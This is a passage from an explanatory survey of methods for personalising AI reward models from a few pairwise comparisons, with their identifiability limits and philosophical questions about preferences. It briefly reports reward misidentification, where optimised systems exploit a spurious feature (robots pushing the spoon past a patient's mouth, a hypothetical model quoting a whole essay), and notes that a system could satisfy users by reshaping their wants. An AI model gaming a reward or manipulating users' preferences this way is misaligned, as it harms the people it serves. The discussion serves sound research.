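Here d_s is the difference between the basis scores of the two replies in comparison s, and I is the identity matrix. The factor σ′ is the slope of the logistic function, which is largest when the model gives both replies an equal chance of being picked. H is larger in directions her picks have tested more, so the next question should lie in the direction where H is smallest.

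After the student's five picks, H is about 2.2 in the direction where praise and brevity go together and about 1.4 in the direction where they conflict. PReF should therefore offer her a long, warm reply and a short, blunt one. HyRe's disagreement rules lead to the same kind of pair. But HyRe chooses from existing pairs, while PReF steers a language model to write two replies whose basis scores lie half a step to either side of zero in the chosen direction. Shenfeld and colleagues say 10 to 20 questions are needed.

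### Prototypes and ideal points

A basis function that simply scores brevity has no notion of enough. If the student's weight on it is positive, a 50-word reply beats a 100-word reply and a one-word reply beats both, other things being equal. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, avoid this by giving each user an ideal point. In the version called PAL-A, a network f places responses and ideal points in a common space, and the user prefers whichever response lands closer to her point:

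distance_u(x, y) = ‖f(x, y) − f(a_u)‖², with a_u = Σ_k w_k p_k

Chen and colleagues call this distance the reward, so in PAL-A a lower reward is better. The prototypes p_k are points learned from many people, and the user's point a_u is a weighted average of the prototypes, with non-negative weights that sum to 1. If one prototype stands for people who like 50-word replies and another for people who like 500-word replies, a user in between can prefer 200 words to either extreme. A shared basis can also represent this preference, but only if at least one of its functions is nonlinear in length. For example, weights of 2/3 on −(L − 50)² and 1/3 on −(L − 500)², where L is the number of words, give a reward that peaks at 200 words.

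The prototypes in PAL-B are mappings instead of points. Each mapping turns the prompt into a direction, and the reward measures how well the response lines up with the user's average of these directions. PAL-B can therefore represent a user who wants brief answers about mathematics but detailed comments on essays, as long as some mixture of the prototypes has that pattern. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of their formula, in which the basis functions multiply features of the prompt by features of the response.

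PAL handles opposite tastes by having a prototype for each. Chen and colleagues test it with two prototypes on pairs of summaries, where a simulated majority prefers the longer summary and a minority prefers the shorter. A new user supplies between 2 and 20 comparisons. Before she has supplied any, the average of the earlier users' points can serve as her provisional point.

### A distribution over kinds of user

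All these methods give the user one best set of weights, whether she has made three comparisons or three hundred. Variational preference learning (VPL) also tracks uncertainty about the user's preferences. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user by a short list of hidden numbers, z. An encoder network takes the user's comparisons as input and returns a probability distribution over z. The reward model then takes z as an additional input when it scores a response.

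If there were only two kinds of user, one that likes detail and one that likes concision, the encoder's job would be ordinary Bayesian updating. Suppose a person of either kind picks the reply that suits them 88% of the time, and the two kinds are equally common. After one concise pick, the probability that the user likes concision is 88%. After two it is 98%, and after one pick of each sort it is back to 50%. With many possible values of z, the exact calculation would require an average over all of them. VPL instead trains the encoder and the reward model to maximise a lower bound on the log-probability of the picks:

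E_q[log P(picks | z)] − KL(q(z | comparisons) ‖ p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution and p is the starting distribution, which is the same for every user. The expectation is high when z helps the reward model predict what the user picked. The Kullback–Leibler term penalises differences between q and p. For a new user, the encoder processes her comparisons once, with no further fitting. The method needs comparisons grouped by person, but no names or demographic details.

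The penalty can lead the encoder to ignore the comparisons. If z improves the predictions only slightly, the encoder can do best by returning p for every user, which incurs no penalty. Lee, Kweon and colleagues cite evidence that VPL fails in this way when comparisons are scarce. Bose and colleagues likewise saw little change in VPL's description of a user as they gave it more examples.

Comparisons also determine only differences in reward, so the learned rewards can have very different scales for different users. This makes it hard to train one language model for all users. Poddar and colleagues address this by bounding the rewards with a pairwise classification scheme.

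Variational reward factorization (VRF), by Lee, Kweon and colleagues, combines a distribution over users with a shared basis. Its encoder turns each comparison into a Gaussian distribution, then combines these distributions by weighting each mean by one over its variance. If one comparison gives a mean of 1 with variance 1 and another gives a mean of 3 with variance 4, the combined distribution has a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.8.

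Each basis function also has a Gaussian in the same space. A function gets more weight the closer its Gaussian is to the user's, and the distance depends on differences in both mean and spread. For example, if two basis functions have means of 1 and 3, each with variance 1, and the temperature is 1, their weights for the user at 1.4 are 0.92 and 0.08.

During training, VRF makes the prediction more cautious when the basis functions disagree about a pair:

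P = σ(μ / √(1 + πv/8))

Here μ is the weighted mean of the basis functions' gaps for that pair and v is their weighted variance. If all of a user's weight is on a function with a gap of 1, v is 0 and the prediction is 73%. If her weight is split equally between gaps of 3 and −1, the mean is still 1, but v is 4 and the prediction falls to 65%. Dividing by a positive number never changes which reply is favoured. The uncertainty affects what the system learns and how it sets the weights, but the system later scores each reply with the ordinary weighted sum, which is a single number.

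A weakness of the combining rule is that the variance of the combined Gaussian falls with every comparison, even when the comparisons contradict each other, because it depends only on the separate variances. Means of 3 and −3, each with variance 1, give a mean of 0 with variance 0.5, as two means of 0 would. The contradiction may still have an effect later, because a user who lands between two basis functions gets mixed weights and more cautious predictions in training.

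### Learning how to adapt

Fitting weights from scratch ignores what is already known about people in general. Meta Reward Modeling, by Cai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *One Adapts to Any*, uses a weighted sum of shared reward functions but also learns the weights from which every new user should start. It then takes a few small steps:

w ← w − α ∇L(w)

L is the Bradley–Terry penalty on the user's comparisons and α is the step size. Suppose the student's weights on praise and brevity start at (0.5, 0.5), α is 0.4, and she picks a short, blunt reply over a long, warm one. One step moves her weights to (0.3, 0.7). If they start at (0.9, 0.1), the same choice moves them to (0.62, 0.38), which still favours praise. With so few steps, the starting point acts much like a prior belief about users.

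Training finds good starting weights by running the adaptation on earlier users. It splits each user's comparisons in two, adapts the weights to one part and tests them on the other. It then adjusts the starting weights and the shared functions so that the next adaptation works better. If every user counted equally, the starting weights would suit the majority, so Cai and colleagues give more influence to users whose choices the adapted model still predicts badly.

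Few-shot preference optimisation (*FSPO*; Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) puts the user's comparisons into the prompt instead of fitting user weights. It fine-tunes a language model on data from many users so that the model learns to use these comparisons. In one of the paper's illustrations, a user prefers a quiet birthday dinner and a film to a big party. When she later asks for a new hobby, the model suggests photography, which she can do at her own pace.

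One method computes the reward from the model's own probabilities. A response scores β log(π/π_ref), where π is the probability the fine-tuned model gives it after reading the user's comparisons and π_ref is its probability under the original model. One of the training rules pushes the gap in log(π/π_ref) between the preferred and rejected responses towards 1/(2β), which is 5 when β is 0.1. This rule penalises gaps above or below the target, whereas the Bradley–Terry penalty keeps falling as the gap grows.

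Singh and colleagues treat N comparisons as a code of N binary digits, which can distinguish at most 2^N users, so five comparisons allow 32 and ten allow 1,024. Fewer can be distinguished in practice, since many pairs split people in the same way. Their model learns the code through fine-tuning on more than a million synthetic preferences, which language models generated by playing invented users. This fine-tuning may well be necessary. Barreto and colleagues put ten ranked examples into the prompts of Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o without it, and the two models predicted simulated users' preferences no better than chance.

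In an optional step, the model first writes a description of the user and then uses it to answer. Training rewards descriptions that are close to the true profile, which is available because the users are invented. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) bases its whole method on a written persona. A language model reasons about why the user made her choices and writes a persona from that reasoning. The system then selects her most informative past interactions and puts them in the reward model's prompt with the persona.

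A user can read such a persona and object to it, which she can't do with a list of weights. But a written persona tends to include only one explanation of the user's choices. The student's picks fit "likes encouragement" and "likes short replies" almost equally well. A persona that mentions only encouragement leaves out the second explanation, whereas HyRe would keep some weight on both.

### Adding responses that nobody has labelled

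Comparing responses takes effort from the user, but a language model can easily write any number of them. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses LoRe's formula, with the same non-negative weights, and adds a large pool of responses that no user has judged. The system predicts which of these a given user would like and trains on its predictions.

Guessing about a single response requires a score that means the same thing for every prompt, which comparisons don't provide. Suppose the preferred and rejected responses score 101 and 100 for one prompt, and 1 and 0 for another. These scores rank both pairs correctly, but the rejected response to the first prompt scores far above the preferred response to the second. PerSPL therefore adds a small penalty on the square of each pair's average score, which pulls both pairs towards 0.5 and −0.5. This treats the typical pair for every prompt as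 equally good, which is wrong if both responses to one prompt are excellent and both responses to another are useless.

Next, the system fits a curve for each user that converts a score into the probability that the user chose a reply with that score. It marks unlabelled replies as liked if their probability is above a threshold, such as 80%, and as disliked if it is below 20%, and ignores the rest. It then retrains the reward model from a random start on the real comparisons and the guessed labels, and repeats the cycle.

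On data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers, each new user supplied 12 comparisons, so her curve was based on 24 scores. The unlabelled responses contain no new information about her, but they can help the model learn what kinds of responses exist and apply her known tastes more consistently. They can also reinforce a mistake. If the system has wrongly concluded that the student wants praise, it will mark praising replies as liked and train on them, and only her real comparisons can correct it.

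### Weights on named rewards

Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM) doesn't need comparisons from other people. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) start from a list of rewards that the designers have named and can already compute. They use 16 for writing stories, 21 for captioning images and 29 for summarising radiology reports. For each reward they train a specialist, a copy of one base model with a small set of adjusted parameters. The user's comparisons determine how to mix the specialists.

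BPM starts with a prior over weights that are non-negative and sum to 1, with every reward equally important on average. For each comparison, it computes how much the two outputs differ on each reward and divides by the largest difference. This keeps the direction of the contrast and discards its size, so a pair of nearly identical outputs counts as much as a pair of very different ones. The chance that the user picks output A is then

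P(A) = σ(wᵀd / τ)

where d is the scaled difference and the temperature τ describes how haphazardly she chooses. BPM estimates τ along with the weights. LoRe has no such parameter and can make a user look haphazard only by mixing basis functions that disagree.

If the named rewards are praise and brevity, the temperature is 0.5 and all mixtures are equally likely at first, the student's five picks give brevity an average weight of 0.64 and praise 0.36. As in LoRe, only the fifth pick affects the weights. But LoRe gave brevity all the weight because it chose the single best-fitting mixture, while BPM averages over every mixture that remains plausible. More pairs in which praise and brevity go together would not change the average.

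The average weights then set the mixture of specialists:

θ = Σ_k w_k θ_k

Here θ_k stands for the parameters of specialist k. The merged model combines 0.64 of the brevity specialist's adjustments with 0.36 of the praise specialist's, and the system needs no further training for this user. However, mixing the parameters in these proportions does not necessarily mix the behaviours in the same proportions. Shen and colleagues assume that it does. They need this assumption to claim that the merged model is the best available, but not to build it.

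Because the designers named the rewards, a weight of 0.64 on brevity has a clear meaning. But a user who cares about something missing from the list can express it only through listed rewards that happen to correlate with it. BPM's weights also can't be negative. A competing method that allows negative weights often produced outputs that simulated users liked better, although it also merged the specialists differently. In simulations with 10 and 25 comparisons, BPM's uncertainty ranges were about as wide as those from the prior alone.

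### The methods compared

The last column of the table gives the number of comparisons researchers supplied or recommended, which may be more than a method needs. Bose and colleagues gave VPL and LoRe the same comparisons from new users, and Xu and colleagues tested Meta Reward Modeling with the same 12 comparisons as PerSPL.

| Method | What it learns from other people | What it fits for the new user | Comparisons from the new user |
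| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HyRe | A hundred heads, from pooled comparisons without identities | Positive weights on the heads | 1 to 20 |
| LoRe | Basis functions | Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | About 4, 9 or 50 |
| PReF | Basis functions | Signed weights | 10 to 20, chosen by the system |
| PAL | Prototype points or mappings | Non-negative weights that sum to 1 | 2 to 20 |
| Reward features | Basis functions and the network beneath them | Signed weights | 10, 30 or 50 |
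| VPL | An encoder and a reward model that takes z as input | A distribution over z, in one pass | About 4, 9 or 50 |
| VRF | An encoder and basis functions with their own Gaussians | A Gaussian, which sets non-negative weights | A small set |
| Meta Reward Modeling | Basis functions and starting weights | Weights, in a few steps from the start | 12 in one test |
| FSPO | A language model trained on invented users | Nothing; the comparisons go into the prompt | A few |
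| SynthesizeMe | No set of basis functions; it prompts a language model | A written persona and selected past interactions | Depends on the user's history |
| PerSPL | Basis functions, with help from unlabelled responses | Non-negative weights and a curve from scores to probabilities | 12 in one test |
| BPM | Nothing; designers name the rewards | A distribution over non-negative weights, and a temperature | 10 to 500 |

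## What a few comparisons can and cannot determine

Most of the methods in the table can work with 50 or fewer comparisons from a new user, and HyRe can start with one. Having so few comparisons limits how precisely a system can describe what the user wants. More comparisons would remove some of these limits, but others would remain however many she answered, because different accounts of what she wants can predict the same answers. A reward is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it.

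### How much one comparison reveals

Five comparisons have 2^5, or 32, possible sets of answers, so they can separate at most 32 value hypotheses. Identifying one of HyRe's hundred heads would take at least seven comparisons. Seven would be enough only if the user always picked the response that scores higher under her true reward function and each question split the remaining heads almost evenly.

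People are less consistent than that. Suppose a user's choices match her true reward 75% of the time. Information theory measures what an answer reveals in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. Each of her comparisons carries at most

1 + 0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25 ≈ 0.19 bits

Identifying the correct one of 100 equally likely hypotheses takes log₂ 100, or 6.64 bits. If the user's choices match her reward 75% of the time, that requires at least about 36 comparisons. Five comparisons provide at most 0.94 bits, slightly less than one fully reliable yes-or-no answer. The minimum falls from 36 to 30 if the system may name the wrong hypothesis one time in ten, and from 36 to 15 if the user's choices instead match her reward 88% of the time. Poorly chosen comparisons raise the minimum. A comparison provides only about 0.07 bits, for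 example, if hypotheses with 90% of the probability predict the same choice. These figures come from simple arithmetic, not from a published study.

A system can predict many of her choices without singling out one hypothesis. Suppose 50 of the hypotheses favour short replies, the other 50 favour long ones, and they also differ in other ways. To choose between a short reply and an otherwise similar long one, the system only needs to know which half fits her. After five comparisons between a short reply and a long one, the majority of her picks indicates the right half about 90% of the time, although no single hypothesis can have more than 2% of the weight.

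A few comparisons can improve HyRe's weighted average even when they are too few to single out one of a hundred heads. With as few as five comparisons for each target, the adapted ensembles of Lee and colleagues outperformed leading reward models of similar size on RewardBench. Similarly, Shen and colleagues found that simulated users preferred BPM's merged models to an equal mixture after as few as ten comparisons, even though many different weights remained plausible. The average is less useful when the remaining hypotheses predict different choices. If half of those that predict a preference for short replies also predict a preference for praise, and the other half for criticism, five comparisons about length won't help the system choose between a short reply that praises and a short reply that criticises.

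### Qualities that always appear together

Suppose every critical reply the student sees is candid, harsh and longer than the praising replies, which are neither candid nor harsh. BPM gives her non-negative weights on candour, harshness and brevity that sum to 1. Her picks can at best determine the combined weight on candour and harshness, because no pair of replies differs in only one of the two.

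If her weights on candour and harshness add up to 0.6, she might put all of it on candour or all of it on harshness. Both profiles predict the same picks for every pair she has seen. Their predictions differ when the system offers her a gentle, candid reply and a harsh, evasive one of the same length. If the replies differ by one point in each quality, the gentle reply scores 0.6 points higher under the candour profile and 0.6 points lower under the harshness profile.

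Shen and colleagues prove a general version of this. They divide a user's weights into a part that affects her predicted choices on the compared pairs and a part that doesn't. Once the first part is fixed, the comparisons don't change the system's beliefs about the second. Here, the split between candour and harshness comes entirely from the prior. If the prior treats them alike, BPM gives each an average weight of 0.3 and doesn't favour either of the new replies. HyRe has the same problem, since two heads that differ only in how they weigh candour and harshness make the same mistakes on her comparisons, so the heads' relative weights never change.

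The same proof shows that n comparisons can inform at most n independent directions in the space of weights. BPM uses 29 rewards for radiology summaries, which leaves 28 free directions because the weights must sum to 1. Five comparisons can inform at most five of these, so the prior determines at least 23. LoRe with five basis functions has only four free directions, so five varied comparisons could in principle inform all four, but only if those functions can describe the user's preferences.

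The obvious remedy is to show the student a gentle, candid reply next to a harsh, evasive one. PReF's rule for choosing questions is designed to find such gaps, but it can only search for differences in qualities that its basis functions measure. If none of them distinguishes candour from harshness, the rule won't show that this comparison is missing.

### Rewards that predict choices but fail when optimised

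A reward model may predict a person's choices from a feature that is only correlated with what they care about, which researchers call causal confusion. This does little harm while the correlation holds, but a system that optimises the reward can produce outcomes that have the feature without what the person cares about.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this with simulated robots. They wrote a true reward for each of three tasks, used it to generate 52,326 comparisons between robot movements, and fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the comparisons. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

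| Task | Held-out accuracy of the learned reward | Success when optimising the learned reward | Success when optimising the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In the feeding task, most of the recorded movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. The learned reward depended on the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth instead of the distance between them. When the spoon is 10 centimetres in front of the mouth, both are 10, and both fall to 0 as it arrives. Past the mouth, the difference becomes negative, so a reward for making it smaller keeps rising. The robot learned to move the spoon towards and even behind the patient's head. Its behaviour scored 277 under the learned reward but −27 under the true reward.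 A robot trained on the true reward scored 124 under the learned reward and 129 under the true one.

High held-out accuracy did not reveal the problem, because the held-out comparisons came from the same kinds of movement as the training data. Some of the learned rewards were more than 99% accurate and still led to poor behaviour. In the reaching task, removing irrelevant features from the input helped almost in proportion to the number removed. Tien and colleagues also recommend collecting broader data and asking further questions during training, since more comparisons of the original kind would mostly repeat the same correlations.

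Suppose the student prefers specific comments, which usually quote the sentence they discuss. A reward model could predict her picks well by counting quotations. If the system uses this model to choose among four ordinary replies, it will probably choose a specific one. But a language model trained extensively to maximise the same reward might learn to return most of her essay in quotation marks. Tien and colleagues didn't test language models, so their success rates don't apply here, but the wordy summaries that Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues observed look like a milder failure of the same kind.

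### When every hypothesis is false

Suppose the student wants encouragement on early drafts and criticism on final ones. The system has only two hypotheses, that she always wants praise and that she always wants criticism. Both are false, so the set of hypotheses is misspecified.

If 60% of her comparisons concern early drafts, the praise hypothesis is wrong about 40% of them and the criticism hypothesis about 60%. After five comparisons, the praise hypothesis has made one fewer mistake on average, and HyRe's weights favour it by about 2.7 to 1. After 50 comparisons, it has made ten fewer mistakes on average, which gives odds of about 22,000 to 1. The system becomes almost certain of a hypothesis that is wrong about every final draft. If 60% had concerned final drafts instead, it would have become just as certain of the criticism hypothesis.

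Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the weight concentrates on the best-performing heads, and that reweighting cannot recover a target reward that no combination of the ensemble's heads can produce. Shen and colleagues prove a similar result for BPM. With enough sufficiently varied comparisons, its estimates converge on the weights and temperature that predict the user's choices with the lowest average penalty, even if no weights describe her correctly.

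The result also depends on what a method treats as a hypothesis. BPM's hypotheses are mixtures, so it moves towards the best mixture. HyRe treats each head as a hypothesis, so it moves towards the best single head, even when a mixture would do better. Suppose three heads err on 30%, 32% and 34% of a user's comparisons, never on the same one, and each head scores the reply it prefers one point higher. With equal weights the ensemble is always right, because two correct heads outvote the one that errs. After about 25 typical comparisons, the best head has more than half the weight, so the ensemble always agrees with it and is now wrong 30% of the time. This is an extreme case, since the mistakes of real heads overlap, but it suggests that HyRe's rule suits a handful of comparisons better than a long history.

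How well a real ensemble covers different preferences has to be measured. Lee and colleagues reweighted theirs separately using comparisons about helpfulness and comparisons about harmlessness, two goals that often conflict. Accuracy rose from 66.3% to 68.4% on helpfulness and from 50.9% to 57.7% on harmlessness, while reward models fine-tuned on each dataset reached 73.0% and 73.3%. Lee and colleagues take the consistent gains as a sign that the ensemble's coverage is sufficient in practice. But reweighting closed only about 30% of the gap to the fine-tuned model in each case, so the ensemble contains some of the relevant differences but may not contain enough. The remaining gap does not measure coverage alone, because fine-tuning could change the network itself and learn from whole datasets.

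### What Bradley–Terry fitting recovers

The Bradley–Terry model may not accurately describe how people choose. It assumes that odds multiply, so a user who favours reply A over B by 3 to 1 and B over C by 3 to 1 must favour A over C by 9 to 1.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, examine what happens when this assumption fails. They prove that, with unlimited data, fitting finds the scores whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the real ones. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over pairs according to how often each appears in the data. If the developer's model can express scores that reproduce the real probabilities exactly, fitting finds them. Otherwise, the result depends partly on which pairs the system showed.

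Suppose the student chooses among replies of 100, 150 and 200 words, and the longer ones are warmer. She prefers the warmer reply when the lengths differ by 50 words, and the shorter one when they differ by 100. She therefore prefers 150 words to 100, 200 to 150, and 100 to 200. If she picks the reply she prefers 75% of the time and sees each pair equally often, the three replies get equal scores.

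Now suppose that almost all her comparisons are between the 100-word and 150-word replies, and the rest are split equally between the other two pairs. The best fit puts the 150-word reply 1.1 points above the 100-word one, with the 200-word reply halfway between. The model then predicts that she picks 150 words over 200, and 200 over 100, each 63% of the time. In both cases she actually picks the other reply more often, and more data in the same proportions would not correct the predictions.

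Pukdee and colleagues also identify a case in which the Bradley–Terry assumption always holds. For each prompt, the preferred response comes from one source and the rejected response comes independently from another. The reward is then

r(x, y) = log(p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x))

where p₊ and p₋ are the probabilities that each source produces response y to prompt x. A response three times as common among the preferred ones gets a reward of 1.1. If a developer takes all the preferred responses from a strong language model and all the rejected ones from a weak model, the reward measures how typical a response is of the strong model. The fit may be perfect even though no user's preferences went into it.

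### Hidden context

A deadline that the student never mentions is an example of what *Distributional Preference Learning* calls hidden context, which is anything that affects a person's judgments but is not an input to the reward model. This includes their circumstances, their identity, the criterion they applied and their lapses of attention.

One of its examples is an assistant that advises high-school students on university applications. Most of the assistant's users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on all users' pooled comparisons teaches the assistant to mention the grant less often. This slightly improves the replies for most users but deprives the low-income minority of information they need to afford university.

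A single person's data can hide the same kind of conflict. Suppose praise is worth one point more to the student than criticism on 80% of days, but criticism is worth ten points more on the other 20%, when a deadline is near. On average, criticism is worth 1.2 points more. For a second student, criticism is worth only one point more near a deadline, so praise is worth 0.6 points more on average. If both students always pick what they want that day, each picks praise 80% of the time. Each pick shows which reply is better that day but not by how much, so no number of such comparisons can show that the assistant should, on average, criticise the first student and praise the second.

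*Distributional Preference Learning* proves that this problem is general. Without further assumptions, even unlimited comparisons cannot always determine which response has the highest average value across hidden contexts. The paper also proves that standard fitting ranks responses by their average value if the hidden context only adds random variation that is independent for each response, follows the same distribution for all of them and meets a mild condition on its shape. Occasional careless reading might meet these conditions, but a deadline does not, because it systematically favours one kind of reply.

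As a remedy, the paper proposes a reward model that gives each response a distribution of scores instead of a single number. In one test, some comparisons reflected helpfulness and others harmlessness, but the labels didn't record which. When the model learned from one kind at a time, the responses accounted for 89% and 77% of the variation in its scores. When the two kinds were mixed, the share fell to 53%. Developers can tell from a low share that something relevant is missing, but not what it is. Five comparisons are also far too few to estimate such a distribution for a single user, and telling the system about the deadline would help more.

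### Wants and errors

A person's choices depend on what she wants and on how well she chooses, and an observer sees only the result. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe her with two parts. One is a reward function R, and the other is a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and contains all her biases and mistakes. Her observed behaviour π satisfies

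p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is almost trivial. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because some planner would produce that behaviour whatever the reward is. The student who usually picks praise may want praise and choose sensibly, or she may want criticism and reliably choose the opposite of what she wants. Watching more of her choices doesn't help, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume perfect knowledge of what she would do in every situation. They add that, whatever an assistant then does for her, its shortfall under some reward consistent with her behaviour is at least half the worst possible.

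Simplicity is not enough reason to reject the second explanation, even if it seems contrived. If an explanation consists of a planner and a reward, reversing the sign of both gives the same behaviour, and the reversed explanation is almost as short. Some very short explanations are also useless. One gives a reward of 1 to whatever the student does and 0 to everything else, which makes her every choice perfect by definition.

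Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a sensible person's account of her wants and errors would be much more complex than these. It would have to specify each bias in detail, including, for example, that irrelevant numbers can change how much people will pay for goods and that the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. This part of the argument is plausible but informal. The result about reversed signs is firmer, because it requires only a programming language in which reversing two signs adds little to a program's length.

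The methods described so far avoid the problem by assumption. The Bradley–Terry model, for example, assumes that a student does not reliably pick against her own wants. Her comparisons cannot test this assumption, because the reversed explanation predicts each pick equally well. If the system gave that explanation a starting probability of 1%, the probability would still be 1% after a thousand picks.

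Few people always choose the opposite of what they want, so it is reasonable to make modest assumptions about how people choose. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) shows that such assumptions are sometimes enough to infer preferences from choices. Its example is a government that must decide whether to quarantine travellers who may have a dangerous disease. Let c be the loss from quarantining a healthy traveller and 1 − c the loss from releasing an infected one. The best rule is to quarantine anyone whose probability of infection is at least c. If the government quarantines anyone whose probability is at least 20%, then c is 0.2 and the government treats a missed infection as four times as bad as an unnecessary quarantine.

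An observer can infer c because test results are sometimes uncertain. If tests were always conclusive, every government would quarantine the infected and release the healthy, and any c between 0 and 1 would fit those decisions. When cases are uncertain, the number of decisions an observer needs is proportional to 1/(dε), where ε is the allowed error and d measures how common cases near the threshold are. Halving the allowed error therefore doubles the number of decisions needed.

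A doctor treating suspected heart attacks might ignore part of each patient's record. Laidlaw and Russell prove that her decisions can still reveal c exactly if she chooses the best rule available given what she does consider. Under an additional smoothness condition, this is true even if the observer doesn't know what she ignores.

These results narrow the possibilities, but they do not refute Armstrong and Mindermann. Laidlaw and Russell assume that a person always prefers a correct decision to an incorrect one, which rules out someone who aims to be wrong. They also assume that the observer knows how the available information relates to the correct decision. This is reasonable for quarantine, since one can find out later who was infected, but nothing comparable can establish whether the student should have picked the praise.

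Some of her preferences do have the right form. Suppose the assistant can flag possible contradictions in her essay and state how likely each is to be real, and she prefers replies that flag those at 30% or above. If she reads the percentages correctly, c is 0.3 and a missed contradiction is about 2.3 times as bad for her as a false alarm. But if she misreads a stated 30% as 60%, c is 0.6 and a false alarm is worse for her than a missed contradiction. Her picks are the same in both cases, so the system needs evidence about how she understands probabilities to distinguish them.

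Armstrong and Mindermann agree that assumptions can solve the problem. People often agree about what somebody else wants and where that person goes wrong, and Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions that go beyond a preference for simple explanations. In practice, we therefore need to work out which assumptions hold for a particular user. Asking the student a month later whether she regrets her picks can help, but only if we assume that her later judgment is more reliable.

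### How the assumed choice model changes the reward

Even if a person chooses sensibly, a system needs to know what she is judging. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, compare two assumptions about how people judge short segments of behaviour, such as a few seconds of driving. The usual assumption is that people prefer the segment with the higher partial return, the sum of the rewards within it. Knox and colleagues propose instead that people prefer the segment with the lower regret, a measure of how far it departs from the best available decisions. When actions have predictable outcomes,

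regret = V(start) − (rewards in the segment + V(end))

where V is the total future reward a person could get from a state by acting as well as possible from then on.

Suppose each step costs one point until a robot reaches its goal, and the robot starts four steps away. In the first segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in the second it takes two steps away. Both segments have a partial return of −2, so the usual model predicts that people choose each equally often. The regret of the first segment is −4 − (−2 − 2) = 0, and that of the second is −4 − (−2 − 6) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first segment 98% of the time.

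The two assumptions can also lead a system to infer different rewards from the same choice. In one example, Knox and colleagues compare two driving segments. In the first, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it when the segment ends. In the second, a car escapes an imminent crash with only a scrape. Most people would presumably prefer the second. A system that assumes partial return must then infer that scraping the wall is better than driving towards it unharmed, whereas one that assumes regret can infer that crashes are bad and that the second driver avoided one.

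Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by the regret model identify a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one. The partial-return model lacks this guarantee in several settings, including when people choose without noise. They also collected people's comparisons of behaviour in a simple grid world. The regret model predicted these choices better, and the rewards learned with it led to better behaviour. But the regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely in subjects they know little about.

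The two models make the same predictions if both segments start from the same state, have predictable outcomes and finish the task. For a chatbot, this could be a single question with a self-contained answer. The models' predictions can differ when a reply is one step in a longer project, such as the student's essay. She may pick the critical reply because it leaves her with a better draft. A system that assumes she judges only the reply will infer that she likes being criticised, and may keep criticising her when there is no draft left to improve. If she instead picks praise because it is pleasant to read, a system that assumes she is judging progress will infer that praise improves her essays.

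## Whether a person's comparisons express the person's values

Suppose a system overcame all these limits and correctly predicted every choice the student would make between two comments on a draft. Another student might make the same choices. A year later, the first student is glad of the feedback she got, while the second feels that the assistant flattered her and that her writing suffered. The assistant seems to have failed the second student, even though it predicted her choices perfectly. Whether it did fail her depends on how a person's choices relate to what she cares about. Philosophers disagree about this, and psychologists have found that people's choices are less settled than philosophers tend to assume.

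### Taking preferences as they are

On the simplest view, a person's actual preferences are the right target, and a system that predicts them perfectly has nothing left to learn. One reason for this view is that an observer can record what a person picks, but not what they would endorse after a year of thought. Another is a set of theorems from economics, described in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, showing that a single utility scale can reproduce any choices that obey certain rules of consistency.

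The moral argument for this view is stronger. The essay and the life it is meant to help with are the student's own. A developer who decides that she needs criticism even though she picks praise is replacing her judgment with his, and he knows far less about her than she does. If he replies that students often regret such picks, he is still appealing to her preferences, because regret is one of them.

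But a person's authority over her own life is mainly the authority to decide. If a waiter correctly guesses what a guest wants and brings it unasked, the guest gets that meal without having decided to order it. The student also used her authority when she asked the assistant to be tough on her draft, so respecting her authority doesn't settle whether the assistant should follow her instruction or her picks.

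Preferences also adapt to circumstances. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum have argued that people come to want what is available to them. For example, a student who has only received praise may stop wanting anything else. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) points out that satisfying expressed preferences is therefore a poor test of an AI system. A system can pass by respecting what people want or by changing what they want to match what they get.

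The objection matters less for small, self-contained tasks. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* accepts learned rewards for tasks like buying groceries or planning a trip, where people readily trade one consideration off against another and a mistake has limited effects. If a user keeps picking bullet points over paragraphs, the assistant can simply give her bullet points.

### Preferences after reflection

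Other philosophers count only the preferences a person would have under better conditions. John Harsanyi distinguished people's manifest preferences from their true ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a good state of mind for choosing. Peter Railton held that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would want the actual person to want. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, but clear fluids would do him more good because milk is hard to digest.

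Harry Frankfurt described second-order desires, which are desires about other desires. An addict, for example, may want a drug and also want not to be moved by that desire. The student may likewise enjoy praise and wish she didn't need it. On these accounts, her picks may be wrong by a standard that comes from her, or from an improved version of her, rather than from a developer.

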